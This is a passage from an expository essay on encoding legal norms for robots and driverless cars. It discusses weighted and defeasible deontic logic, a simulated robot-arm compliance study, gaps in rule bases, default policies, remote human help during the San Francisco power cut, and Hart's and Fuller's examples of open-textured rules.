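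But the score gives every norm the same importance. Imagine a hospital robot with a heavy trolley that can't stop in time. If it goes straight on, it will hit a patient. If it swerves, it will cross a yellow line and block a charging bay. One norm forbids going straight on and two forbid swerving:

| Action | Norms applied | Norms defeated | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight on | 2 | 1 | +1 |
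| Swerve | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The robot hits the patient. Ranking the norm about patients above the others in the superiority relation wouldn't help, because that relation settles conflicts between rules with opposite conclusions, and these three rules forbid different actions without contradicting one another. Writing the norm about patients three times would help, because going straight on would then score 2 − 3 = −1 and swerving 3 − 2 = +1. But copying a rule shouldn't change the verdict, since a programmer might split one norm into several rules just to make the code easier to read.

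### Weights, and facts the robot isn't sure of

The obvious fix is to give each norm a weight. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, by Thorsten Engesser and Agata Ciabattoni, does this and also lets norms depend on what the robot believes ("doxastic" means concerning belief). The robot adds up the weights of the norms each action would violate and takes the action with the lowest total. If hitting a patient has weight 10 and the two minor violations have weight 1 each, the robot swerves, because swerving has a total of 2 and going straight on has a total of 10.

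Contrary-to-duty obligations need no special treatment. Moving the vase roughly receives a higher penalty than moving it gently, whatever positive weights the designers choose, because it violates two duties instead of one.

The main example in the paper is a car with an emergency vehicle approaching from behind. One norm, with weight 1, requires the car to move right. Another, with weight 2, forbids it to move right if a cyclist is there. The car knows about the emergency vehicle but can't tell whether there is a cyclist:

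| Decision | Cost without a cyclist | Cost with a cyclist | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Stay | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Engesser and Ciabattoni have the car judge each decision by its worst case, so it stays where it is. If there is no cyclist, this is the wrong choice, though a reasonable one given the information the car had. They reject averaging over the possibilities because these need not be equally likely. This is a fair objection to treating the two cases as equally probable, but the worst-case rule ignores how likely each case is, so the car would block an ambulance even if the chance of a cyclist were one in a million.

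They also show how to write the norms so that the car can always tell which ones apply. "Do not move right if there is a cyclist" becomes "do not move right if you can't rule out a cyclist". The duty to make way then applies only if the car believes that an emergency vehicle is coming and has ruled out a cyclist. The two norms can no longer conflict, and if the car can't rule out a cyclist, staying in place violates neither. If all the norms have this form and the car's beliefs are true, the decision that is best given the car's beliefs is also best given the facts.

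This works in theory, but it changes the law as well as the robot. A car whose camera never rules out a cyclist would never have a duty to make way for an ambulance, so it would comply with the norm even when it blocked one. The condition about true beliefs doesn't prevent this, because a car with no belief about cyclists has no false belief about them. Designers who write norms this way would need another norm that requires the car to check for cyclists.

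For norms in this form, Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that software can efficiently translate the choice of action into a problem called weighted partial MaxSAT. Some conditions in such a problem must hold, others have weights and may fail, and existing programs search for the solution whose failed conditions have the lowest total weight. Engesser and Ciabattoni haven't yet implemented or tested the translation, and somebody must still choose the weights. If hitting a patient had a weight of 10 and each minor violation a weight of 1, eleven minor violations would outweigh hitting a patient.

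### A robot arm that obeys a sign

The Pac-Man supervisor receives exact positions from the game, whereas a robot has to infer them from its sensors. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Dylan Waldner and colleagues, September 2026) measured how much this matters in a simulation of a robot arm that pushes a cube across a three-by-three grid. The cube is 9 cm wide and each cell 13.3 cm. The arm has to push the cube to the diametrically opposite cell, for example from corner to corner. The shortest path crosses the centre cell, which is normally off-limits.

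Twelve short rules in defeasible deontic logic govern the task. A coloured sign beside the grid determines which of them apply:

- Early in the run the sign turns yellow, which obliges the arm to take the cube to a yellow check-in cell first.
- If the cube arrives there without having been in the centre, the sign turns green, and the centre is then permitted.
- If the cube has already been in the centre, the sign turns red and the arm must stop moving.
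- If the cube is in the centre unlawfully, the arm must push it out to the nearest legal cell.

Two rules for the red sign deliberately conflict, one requiring the cube to be in the centre and the other forbidding it. As with the ambulance outside the park, both options then count as permitted, and when both are permitted, a further rule imposes a duty not to move.

The arm receives a camera image and the positions of its own joints, but not the position of the cube. A learned world model, which is a neural network, predicts the likely result of each push. Small programs called probes then read the cube's predicted position and the sign's colour from the network's internal state. A planner builds a tree of possible plans up to three pushes long, carries out the first push of the plan it selects, and starts again.

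### Three ways to treat a prohibition

Waldner and colleagues compared three agents that use the same planner and world model. The "realistic" agent ignores the law and takes the plan that ends closest to the goal. The "social" agent discards every push that it predicts will end in a forbidden position. The "deviant" agent adds 6.7 cm, half the width of a cell, to a plan's distance from the goal for each violation it predicts, so it breaks the rule only when the plan ends more than 6.7 cm closer to the goal per violation.

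Each agent did 400 runs, 50 for each of eight tasks. The table gives the share of runs in which the cube reached its goal, and the share in which no part of it entered the centre cell unlawfully:

| Agent | Reached the goal | Kept the rule about the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 99.8% | 11.3% |
| Deviant | 95.8% | 44.8% |
| Social | 66.2% | 65.5% |

With all the rules in force, the social agent obeyed the law in 64.7% of runs, 5.9 times as often as the realistic agent. Once the cube has been in the centre unlawfully, the sign turns red and the social agent stops, so most runs with a violation also end in failure. The social agent's lower success rate therefore doesn't measure how much harder obeying the law made the task.

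The social agent responded to the sign. When it could move the cube into the centre, it did so in 7.4% of its decisions if the centre was forbidden and in 53.5% if the sign was green. The realistic agent's rate changed in the opposite direction, from 72.7% when the centre was forbidden to 35.6% when it was permitted. The change in the social agent's behaviour therefore came from the rules, not the layout of the grid.

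In a second experiment, Waldner and colleagues added a rule midway through each run that required the arm to return the cube to its starting cell. They also reset the sign to white, which withdrew any permission to be in the centre. The cube was in the centre at that moment in 152 of 400 runs, and in 112 of these it had been there lawfully until the sign changed. Following the duty to leave the centre, the arm moved the cube out by the next step in 114 of the 152 cases. The cube ended up back in its starting cell in 329 of the 400 runs, without any retraining of the system.

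### What the camera costs

Waldner and colleagues gave a fourth agent the cube's true position to find out how many violations came from faulty perception. This agent used the same rules and planner as the social agent and obeyed the law in 93% of runs. They attribute the 28.3-percentage-point gap to perception and prediction rather than to the legal reasoning.

The predicted position was wrong by 3.1 cm on average. A cube in the middle of its cell has only about 2 cm of space on each side, so an average error is enough to put part of it over the line. In the worst 1% of pushes, the error was at least 19 cm, more than the width of a cell.

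A safety margin greatly improved compliance. When the social agent treated the cube as extending 4 cm further on every side, it obeyed the law in 88.7% of runs. The margin works like subtracting the sensor's possible error from the distance to a cyclist, but here it had no drawback. More runs succeeded, because avoiding violations also kept the sign from turning red. The margin can't compensate for the largest errors. Waldner and colleagues also tried different margins on the same eight tasks, so 4 cm may not suit another task, even on the same table.

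False readings also created duties. The prover derived 129 duties for the social agent to push the cube out of the centre, but in 68 of these cases (53%) the cube wasn't there. For the deviant agent, 57 of 141 such duties were false. A compliance score doesn't reflect these errors, since the agent breaks no rule by making up for a violation that never happened. On a grid, each error wastes a push, but if the duty were to stop and call a supervisor, more than half of the social agent's calls would be false alarms.

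Waldner and colleagues could count these cases because the system logs every verdict with the rule and facts that produced it. Comparing the log with the simulator's record shows whether a failure came from the reasoning or from a wrong fact. The reasoning took 16.6 milliseconds per decision, while the planner took 12.5 seconds for each push.

### One rule, four scores

The rule that the cube must not be in the centre cell looks as clear as a rule can be. But an engineer has to decide whether "the cube" means its midpoint or every part of it, and whether the rule applies all along its path or only where it comes to rest. Waldner and colleagues scored the same runs under all four readings:

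| Agent | Midpoint, at rest | Midpoint, whole path | Every part, at rest | Every part, whole path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 35.2% | 13.8% | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| Deviant | 68.0% | 55.7% | 49.7% | 44.8% |
| Social | 97.8% | 94.8% | 83.3% | 65.5% |

For the social agent, the compliance figure differs by 32.3 percentage points between the most lenient and the strictest reading, which is more than the gap between ordinary and perfect perception. A manufacturer could therefore improve its figure more by choosing a lenient reading than by perfecting the robot's perception. These results don't establish which reading is legally correct. The last two columns also show that in 17.8% of runs, part of the social agent's cube crossed the centre cell on the way to a legal resting place. A planner that checks only where each push ends can't prevent such crossings.

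The agents didn't run again under each reading, so the figures show how the score depends on the definition, not how an agent would behave if its planner enforced a different definition. An agent that had to keep only the midpoint of the cube out of the centre would probably cut the corners more closely, and its score under the strictest reading would fall.

How much of this would carry over to a real robot is unclear. The grid has nine cells, one forbidden area, one object and no people. Waldner and colleagues locked the cube's rotation so it can't turn and catch a corner. The simulator changes the sign according to the cube's true position, so the event that grants or withdraws permission is always correct. The researchers expect further problems on physical hardware, which they haven't tested.

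The study also doesn't include an agent with an ordinary keep-out zone programmed without logic. Such an agent might do as well as the social one on the rule about the centre, though it would need extra code for the sign, the check-in cell and the rule inserted halfway. The results therefore show that defeasible deontic logic can steer a planner, but not that it works better than simpler methods. Planning also takes 12.5 seconds per push, which is acceptable for pushing a cube on an empty table but too slow for driving a car in traffic.

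## When no rule covers the situation

The robot arm worked on a small grid where its designers had planned everything that happened. A car in a city will eventually meet a situation that nobody foresaw when writing its rules. The prover may then finish its search without deriving any verdict, which is different from running out of time. It may also return an ordinary verdict that doesn't account for whatever was new.

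### Eight cases at a junction

The Argentine legal theorists Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin defined a gap exactly in *Normative Systems* (1971). One chooses an action and lists the properties that matter to it. Each combination of properties, present or absent, is a case, so three properties give eight cases. A normative gap is a case in which no rule requires, prohibits or expressly permits the action. Weak permission is not enough to fill the gap.

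Suppose a car wants to turn right at a traffic light that is either red or green. Three properties matter: the colour of the light, whether the turning path is clear, and whether a sign bans turns on red. The rule base contains these norms:

- turning right at a red light is forbidden;
- as an exception, it is permitted if the path is clear and there is no sign;
- turning right at a green light is permitted if the path is clear.

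| Case | Light | Path clear | Sign | Turning right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | yes | no | permitted |
| 2 | red | yes | yes | forbidden |
| 3 | red | no | no | forbidden |
| 4 | red | no | yes | forbidden |
| 5 | green | yes | no | permitted |
| 6 | green | yes | yes | permitted |
| 7 | green | no | no | no verdict |
| 8 | green | no | yes | no verdict |

Cases 7 and 8 are gaps. The six rules written for SPINdle had the same gap, but one could find it there only by thinking of a pedestrian at a green light. With the table, the designers can find it mechanically and close it by adding a rule that forbids turning right whenever the path isn't clear.

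Twenty properties give over a million cases, too many for anyone to read, but an answer set solver can search them. It can discard every combination of properties that yields a verdict, and any combination that remains is a gap.

Trypuz and Kulicki (2011), in *A Norm-Giver Meets Deontic Action Logic*, start from situations instead of rules. For each situation, the norm-giver identifies the actions that the agent can carry out, assigns a status to each one, and then generalises the results into rules. Doing this thoroughly would leave no gaps, but the method assumes that the norm-giver knows what the agent can do in every possible situation. That assumption is usually unrealistic for a car's designers. In such cases, Trypuz and Kulicki say, the norms depend on what the norm-giver believes.

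Their logic also shows that some apparent gaps come from describing an action too coarsely. They treat an action as a set of ways of carrying it out. It is permitted if every way open to the agent is legal, and forbidden if every such way is illegal. Turning right might be neither, because turning with the indicator on is legal and turning without it is not. If these are treated as two separate actions, the first is permitted and the second is forbidden. In a real gap, the action is neither permitted nor forbidden even when it is described as specifically as possible.

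A gap can also appear while the car is driving. In Trypuz and Kulicki's example, a sign requires drivers to turn left or right, and it follows in their logic that driving straight on is forbidden. When an accident closes the road to the left, turning right becomes obligatory. If a second accident then closed the road to the right, the duty to turn would lapse, because an obligatory action must be possible in this logic. It could then no longer be proved that driving straight on is forbidden, although whoever put up the sign didn't intend that.

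### An officer waves the car through a red light

Suppose the light is red and a police officer waves the car straight on. The 1968 Vienna Convention gives the officer's directions precedence over traffic lights, so a human driver would go. The car's rule base forbids driving straight on at a red light but has no predicate for hand signals. The labelling software reports "red", and perhaps a pedestrian in the road, so the prover derives that driving straight on is forbidden, as it would at any other red light.

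The prover reaches a verdict with a valid proof, so this isn't a normative gap, and nothing in the log looks unusual. The table of eight cases wouldn't have exposed the problem either, since it has no column for the officer. The reverse case is more dangerous. If the light is green and the officer holds up her hand to let a fire engine through, the prover returns an express permission to turn right into the fire engine's path.

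Alchourrón and Bulygin had a separate name for this failure, the axiological gap. The rules settle the case but don't account for a property that should have made a difference. To find such a gap, somebody has to know which properties should matter, and that can't be calculated from the existing rules.

Driverless cars have to get through traffic directed by police. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, police had to manage intersections by hand, according to *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a statement by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there. Officials from the City and County of San Francisco had already complained in the slides *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) that eye contact, gestures and conversation on the spot work much faster than the substitutes driverless cars offer.

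Engineers can automatically find some of the words missing from a rule base. As Neufeld explains, SPINdle's output covers only the literals (simple statements and their negations) that occur in the theory. If the car can reverse but no rule mentions reversing, the output contains nothing about it, and software that checks only for prohibitions will let the car reverse. A simple program could compare the planner's actions and the camera's labels with the words in the rule base and flag any that no rule uses, such as the label "officer signalling".

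If the camera software has no such label, there is nothing to compare. The designers could add an alarm for anything the software can't classify. This alarm would probably go off all the time in a city, and it would stay silent if the software confidently labelled the officer a pedestrian.

### What the default decides

When the rules do not determine whether an action is allowed, the robot's software needs a policy. It can allow any action the rules do not forbid (default permission) or forbid any action they do not expressly allow (default prohibition).

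In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026), Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus write default permission and default prohibition as a single rule each. Under default permission, an action is permissible if the program can't prove it impermissible. Under default prohibition, an action is impermissible if the program can't prove it permissible. Criado and Such assume default permission for their office robots and say this is usual in related work. Bringsjord and colleagues are closer to default prohibition, since they want a proof of permissibility for every "meaningful action" the robot performs.

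At the junction, the two policies give these results:

| Situation | Action | Rules alone | Default permission | Default prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light, path clear, no sign | turn right | permitted | allowed | allowed |
| Red light, path clear, no sign | wait | no verdict | allowed | not allowed |
| Green light, pedestrian in the turning path | turn right | no verdict | allowed | not allowed |
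| Red light, officer waves the car on | drive straight on | forbidden | not allowed | not allowed |

Of the two defaults, only prohibition protects the pedestrian at the green light. Neither helps with the officer, because a default applies only when the rules yield no verdict.

Default prohibition would forbid waiting, because no rule mentions it. A car at a red light with a clear path would be allowed only to turn right, even if its passenger wanted to go straight on. If a pedestrian then stepped into the turning path, the car would have no lawful action left. Trypuz and Kulicki call such a situation "deontic hell", and their logic has an axiom that rules it out.

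Default prohibition contradicts itself if it is applied without limits. If no rule covers entering a storeroom, the policy forbids a robot to enter it and also forbids the robot to stay out. The designers therefore have to decide which actions the policy covers and exempt at least one, most obviously waiting. If they also add an express permission to wait, the robot stands still when no rule permits another action.

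Olson and colleagues suggest prohibiting sensitive actions by default, such as sharing personal information, and permitting simple ones, such as walking or sitting. This seems sensible. A car, for example, could need express permission to enter a junction but not to switch on its hazard lights. The log should show when an action was permitted or prohibited by default rather than by a rule, so that the designers can find gaps in the rules.

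### Is everything permitted that the law does not forbid?

Legal theorists have long disagreed about whether the law itself contains such a default. Hans Kelsen held that a legal system has no gaps, because it permits whatever it doesn't forbid. Joseph Raz later defended a similar view of cases the law doesn't address.

Alchourrón and Bulygin objected that Kelsen's principle can mean two things. If "permitted" means weakly permitted, the principle says that whatever is not forbidden is not forbidden, which is true of every legal system but fills no gap. If "permitted" means strongly permitted, the principle says that some norm allows every act that no norm forbids. This is false unless the legislator has enacted such a norm. Many countries have one at least for criminal law, under which nobody may be punished for an act that no law made criminal.

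Whether weak permission is enough depends on who is acting. It is arguably enough for a citizen, because no court can convict her of doing something that no law forbids. For officials it may not be. In 1979 an English judge held that the police could lawfully tap James Malone's telephone, because no law forbade it. Five years later the European Court of Human Rights found that the United Kingdom had violated his right to privacy, because its law didn't make clear enough when the police could do this. Both courts faced the same gap in the law, but the European Court required express legal authority for what officials do to citizens.

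Even if Kelsen was right about the law, his principle wouldn't apply to a robot, because a rule base never contains the whole law. When the prover finds no prohibition, the law may contain none, or a programmer may have left it out. With the incomplete translation of the Highway Code's rule 171, default permission would let a car pull out without waiting for a safe gap, though the law clearly requires it to wait. Designers who adopt either default add a norm of their own, and they ought to defend it as they would any other.

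### When standing still does harm

Whether a robot can justify waiting depends on where it is and what it is doing. A car that stops on a railway crossing is in danger and usually breaking the law. A hospital robot that stops while lifting a patient leaves her hanging in the air.

A logic can also imply that waiting is forbidden when no rule explicitly forbids it. In Trypuz and Kulicki's system, any action that can't be combined with an obligatory action is forbidden. The sign that requires a turn therefore forbids waiting, even with a pedestrian in the road. This derivation is correct for a real duty to act, such as clearing the way for an ambulance, but not for the sign, which only restricts which way drivers may go if they proceed.

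Stationary cars can worsen congestion, as the San Francisco power cut showed on a large scale. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote human for confirmation first. Waymo says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge in requests created a backlog and the delays contributed to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

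*Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (Mass Transit, 2026) reports that San Francisco's mayor texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. to say that one of its cars was keeping a fire engine from an active fire. The city's transportation authority (SFCTA) reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services. An ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and firefighters heading to two fires found their route blocked. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

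SFCTA also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this figure probably counts stoppages rather than cars. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* (Jacobs) reports that Waymo had only a little over 800 cars in the Bay Area, which means many cars must have stopped more than once.

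The power cut is evidence of what can happen when many machines stop and ask a human at the same time. It doesn't test theorem proving, because none of the accounts describes a car that proves its actions permissible. There was no normative gap either, since the cars had a rule for dark signals.

### Asking a human

Bringsjord and colleagues proposed this for a robot that has no verdict. It could work well for two robots in one intensive care unit at night.

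Relying on remote operators becomes harder with a fleet. Waymo had 70 of them for about 3,000 vehicles when city supervisors questioned it in March 2026, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). If each request takes an operator two minutes, 70 operators can answer 35 requests a minute. Hardly any vehicle waits when 30 requests arrive each minute, but when 50 arrive, the queue grows by 15 every minute, and after half an hour a new request waits about 13 minutes.

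A single gap in the rules can cause many requests for human help at once. If the designers overlooked traffic lights that have gone dark, every car near one will request help on the same evening. Staffing based on an average day may therefore be inadequate when human help matters most.

KQED reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for emergency workers. A California law passed in 2024 required operators of driverless cars to have a line by July 2026 that connects emergency workers to a human within 30 seconds. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Cyprus Mail that she wants the federal government to go further and require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures (*Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026).

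More operators wouldn't solve everything. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that a power cut could also have taken down the wireless network, leaving the cars unable to reach an operator. He also speculates that the operators may have answered but the cars judged none of their suggestions acceptable. A robot that requires proofs would face this second problem directly. If the operator tells the car to follow the officer's wave and the prover still derives a prohibition, somebody must have decided beforehand which prevails.

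*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) describes software agents for tasks such as checking medical bills, and a program that rejects any change that would break a stated rule. A human with authority over the system can approve such a change anyway, provided the decision is in the required format. This arrangement is plainly better for the officer's wave, but whenever a human overrides the program, the guarantee depends on that human's judgement.

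Waymo began sending its cars information about power cuts so that they would make fewer requests and cross dark junctions more decisively. This change addresses power cuts, but not other unforeseen situations. In November 2026 the company paused its service in the city again because several cars couldn't navigate flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams, according to Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*.

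Referring a case to humans also assumes that they have an answer. Bringsjord and colleagues concede that their method is useless if people can't formulate an ethical code for the robot. They strongly recommend against using robots in life-or-death situations where nobody can state the governing principles in plain language.

### A fixed fallback manoeuvre

Instead of waiting for an answer, the robot can carry out a manoeuvre that its designers chose in advance. A driverless car might pull over and park. Engineers call the safe state at the end of such a manoeuvre a minimal risk condition.

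Smith has argued for years that a fallback should have to meet a minimum requirement. Under SAE J3016, the industry's standard for driving automation, a level 4 car must reach a minimal risk condition without a human's help, while a level 3 car may rely on a human to take over. In Smith's view, a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs at level 3, which would mean that standing still and calling for help does not count as a fallback.

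The fallback has to satisfy the rules too, and the nearest kerb may be at a bus stop or the entrance to a fire station. Designers would need a short list of manoeuvres for the prover to check in order, such as parking at the kerb, moving clear of the junction, and stopping with the hazard lights on. If all of them break a rule, the robot has to compare violations again.

The fallback is also awkward to write as an ordinary rule. A defeasible rule with no conditions, such as ⇒ O(pull over), would apply all the time, not only when no other rule covers the situation, so the car would keep pulling over on an empty road. The software outside the prover has to detect that no verdict exists and start the manoeuvre.

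A fallback that is safe for one car can also cause problems when many cars use it at once. Smith noticed that some of the stranded robotaxis were blocking others, and suggests that a system that treats each car as independent may struggle to clear the blockage. During the power cut, Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves.

None of this helps with the officer. The fallback starts when there is no verdict, and the prover has one.

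### Arguing from the nearest case

Lawyers often fill a gap in the rules by analogy. They look for a case that the rules settle, argue that the new case resembles it in the respects that matter, and extend the verdict. HYPO, a program that Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland developed in the 1980s, did something similar for trade secret disputes. It compared them with earlier decisions and produced arguments for both sides.

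The simplest version counts shared properties, and the table of eight cases shows why that isn't enough. Take case 7, where the light is green, the path isn't clear and there is no sign. Three cases differ from it in exactly one property:

- case 5, with a clear path, where turning is permitted;
- case 3, with a red light, where turning is forbidden;
- case 8, with a sign, where there is no verdict.

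The nearest settled cases disagree, so the count doesn't decide between them. A person sees at once that case 3 is the better guide, because the pedestrian is the reason for not turning and she is there in both cases. But the rules don't include this reason. Somebody would have to specify which properties serve which purpose, and a designer who had thought about that would probably have added the missing rule already.

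Analogy can help more with the officer. If the camera software recognises her signal, the car could treat it like a green light. But the proof that the car may go then needs an added premise, that the two signals are alike, which is neither a fact from the sensors nor an enacted norm. Courts have the authority to adopt such premises, but even they often may not extend a criminal offence by analogy. It seems best to let a program propose analogies to the people who maintain the rules, and not to let the robot act on them at the junction.

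### Adding a rule on the spot

The most direct way to fill a gap is to write the missing rule while the robot is working. Olson and colleagues let people do this by speaking to the machine. In their example, a woman called Karli first says, "Do not share my medical records." After she marries, she says that the machine may tell her husband what prescriptions she is taking.

The program stores each statement as a norm with three parts: the context in which it applies, the behaviour it concerns, and whether that behaviour is obligatory, optional or impermissible. An earlier method by Olson and Forbus, *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (2022), likewise turned "You should not X" into a formula that makes X impermissible. What the 2026 paper adds is a way to settle conflicts as the statements pile up. Under default prohibition it works roughly like this:

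- a permission creates an exception to an earlier prohibition that covers the same behaviour or more;
- a later prohibition cancels a permission if it covers the same behaviour or more;
- where a prohibition is narrower than a permission, or the two merely overlap, the prohibition prevails, whichever came first.

Olson and colleagues proved that the program never infers that a behaviour is both permissible and impermissible in the same context. They also tested it in a chat program, SocialBot, on 1,536 artificial dialogues that cover the different kinds of conflict. In one, Plato says he likes juice and soda. He tells SocialBot not to share his preferences about drinks with Socrates, then says it may share his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the correct reply is that SocialBot can't say.

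SocialBot gave the correct reply in every dialogue, which shows that the program works as designed on sentences of the expected form. The result shows little about how people would really talk to it, because the researchers constructed the dialogues and supplied the correct replies themselves. They acknowledge that they tested only artificial data and a single action, sharing preferences.

Suppose a remote operator tells the car, "You may drive straight on at a red light if a police officer waves you through." This permission creates an exception to the ban on driving straight on at a red light because it concerns the same behaviour and comes later. A rule added on the spot can fill a normative gap immediately, but the car can use this one only if its camera software can already recognise and label the officer's signal.

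The order of statements can also cause trouble. If the operator later reminds the car not to drive straight on at a red light, the reminder counts as a later prohibition on the same behaviour and cancels the earlier permission to drive on when an officer waves. The car will then ignore the next officer who waves it on. Olson and colleagues intend later prohibitions to work this way, which is the cautious choice for medical records. Lawyers usually presume the opposite, that a later general rule leaves an earlier special exception in force.

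Obligations don't make the program act in this system either. It uses norms only to block plans, so "You must drive on when an officer waves" has the same effect as "You may drive on". The officer's signal is an order, but a car that is only permitted to obey it could stay where it is.

Finally, the program follows the norms of one person at a time and can't weigh those of several. That is usually enough for Karli's medical records, but a car has to deal with its passenger, its operator, the police and the legislator, who won't always agree. It would need a further norm about who may add rules, and a way to check that someone who looks like a police officer is one.

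## When the words of a rule do not settle the case

The rule base had no predicate for the officer's signal when she waved the car through the red light. A rule base can also fail to settle a case when it has the right predicate, because nobody has decided what the rule's wording covers.

### Vehicles in the park

In a lecture at Harvard in 1957, the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly keeps out cars, but Hart was less sure about bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. He concluded that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of debatable cases.

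Suppose a delivery robot arrives at the park gate. It has six wheels and a motor, but it is no bigger than a suitcase and moves at walking pace. A dictionary may not settle whether it is a vehicle, because definitions only approximate what people mean. Balkinization (2008), a law blog, notes that some definitions of "vehicle" cover pushchairs. Yet a woman with a pushchair in the park would think you meant her car if you complimented her vehicle.

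In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Schauer (2008) distinguishes foreseeable doubts, such as the one about bicycles, from open texture, the philosopher Friedrich Waismann's term for the way even a precise word can become vague when something unexpected turns up. J. L. Austin's example was a bird that passes every known test for being a goldfinch and then explodes. We wouldn't know what to call it, even if we looked back at our earlier definitions. Delivery robots raise much the same problem for a park rule that a council wrote in 1950.

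A longer definition can settle some cases, but it also creates new doubts. The park rules of Cabarrus County, North Carolina, define a vehicle as a means of conveyance of any kind, except baby carriages and non-motorised bicycles or tricycles. The definition includes sleds, pushcarts and anything that moves by muscle power alone. Under this definition, Hart's rule would allow pushchairs and ordinary bicycles, and probably exclude delivery robots. It would also seem to exclude a wheelchair that its user pushes by hand, which surely nobody wants. It is unclear whether an electric bicycle is "non-motorised" when its motor is switched off, or whether roller skates are a means of conveyance. The county could define these terms too, but the new definitions would contain words with doubtful cases of their own.

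### Deciding before the proof begins

In defeasible deontic logic, Hart's rule could be

park, vehicle ⇒ O(¬enter).

If the facts include "vehicle", the prover derives that the robot may not enter. Otherwise it derives no prohibition, and entering is weakly permitted. The prover has no separate result for something that is arguably a vehicle, so leaving the word undecided has the same effect as deciding that the robot isn't one. As with "dressed" and "undressed" in the curtains rule, using the opposite label would reverse the result, so the designers decide what happens in doubtful cases when they choose the label.

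They can also add a constitutive norm that a delivery robot counts as a vehicle. This puts the decision in the rule base, where a lawyer can find it, but the prover still takes it as a premise. A classifier that gives the robot a score of 0.6 for being a vehicle doesn't avoid the decision either, because somebody must choose the threshold for adding "vehicle" to the situation description as a fact.

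The program for the British Nationality Act handled "good character" by giving a conditional answer. A lawyer could also use a conditional answer, such as that the robot may enter if it isn't a vehicle, but the robot has to either enter or stay out. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which proposes using formally verified law to train legal AI, offers a weaker guarantee for open-textured terms. The system would certify that an argument covers every required step and that valid deductions connect the steps, but not that the robot is a vehicle.

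### Sleeping in the station

A rule's words can be clear and still give the wrong result. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller asked Hart about a working military truck that some citizens want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck seems to be a vehicle, but keeping it out would not make the park quieter or safer.

Fuller's other example is a law that fines people five dollars for sleeping in a railway station. Police arrest a passenger who nodded off, sitting upright, while waiting for a delayed train at 3 a.m. They also arrest a man who has settled down with a blanket and pillow but hasn't fallen asleep yet. A prover with the predicate "asleep" would derive a violation for the passenger but not for the man with the blanket, although the law was plainly aimed at people like the second man. Schauer thinks this example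 works better than the truck, because one can argue that a truck on a pedestal is no longer a vehicle, but the passenger was certainly asleep.

### A solid line and a broken-down lorry

A self-driving car can face the same problem. A lorry has broken down in front of it, and a solid line separates its lane from the oncoming one. The oncoming lane is empty for as far as the camera can see. The rule is

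solid line ⇒ O(¬cross),

and nothing about "cross" or "solid line" is in doubt. The prover derives that the car may not cross, so the car waits, perhaps for hours. The line is there to prevent collisions with oncoming traffic, and at the moment there isn't any.

Morignot and Nashashibi (2012), in *An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance*, wrote an exception for such cases. Their program recommends crossing the line if the car has stopped behind another vehicle in its lane, its waiting time has run out, and the other lane is clear. The program represents an expired waiting time as a "nervous" driver. The car passes an unloading lorry if its driver is nervous and stays where it is if the driver is relaxed. The program took 389 milliseconds to work through two such examples.

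The exception is too broad. It doesn't require the vehicle in front to have broken down or to be unloading, so it also applies to a car at the back of a queue at a red light. Once the driver becomes nervous, the program would recommend overtaking the whole queue on the wrong side of the road. A companion rule sends the car onto the pavement without requiring the pavement to be clear. Morignot and Nashashibi designed the program to assist drivers, who could ignore bad advice, but a driverless car would need better rules.

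### Exceptions that nobody has written

The designers can narrow the exception:

lorry broken down, other lane clear ⇝ P(cross).

This handles the queue, but the lorry's driver might be standing just behind it, about to step out, or the lorry might have stopped because the road beyond it has collapsed. The difficulty of listing everything that could prevent a rule from applying is called the qualification problem. In defeasible deontic logic, the designers can add each new exception without rewriting the old rules. But the prover can't supply a missing exception, and until somebody writes it, the prover will derive that the car may cross.

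*Intuitions and the modelling of defeasible reasoning* defends defeasible logics against examples from John Horty in which the accepted rules seem to give the wrong conclusion. It argues that some of the examples depend on hidden assumptions, which become extra information that blocks the conclusion once someone writes them down. This is a good defence of the logic, but it doesn't help a car whose designers never thought of a collapsed road.

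Legislators also struggle to write exceptions that cover every case. The UK Highway Code lets drivers cross a solid line, if necessary and safe, to pass a stationary vehicle or to overtake a bicycle, horse or road maintenance vehicle moving at 10 mph or less. The list doesn't include a farm tractor moving at 8 mph. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of methods for automated driving, describes a system with a similar exception for passing a stalled vehicle "with caution", a term that somebody still has to define. The system records whether an exception justified a violation, which helps after an accident.

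### A general exception for necessity

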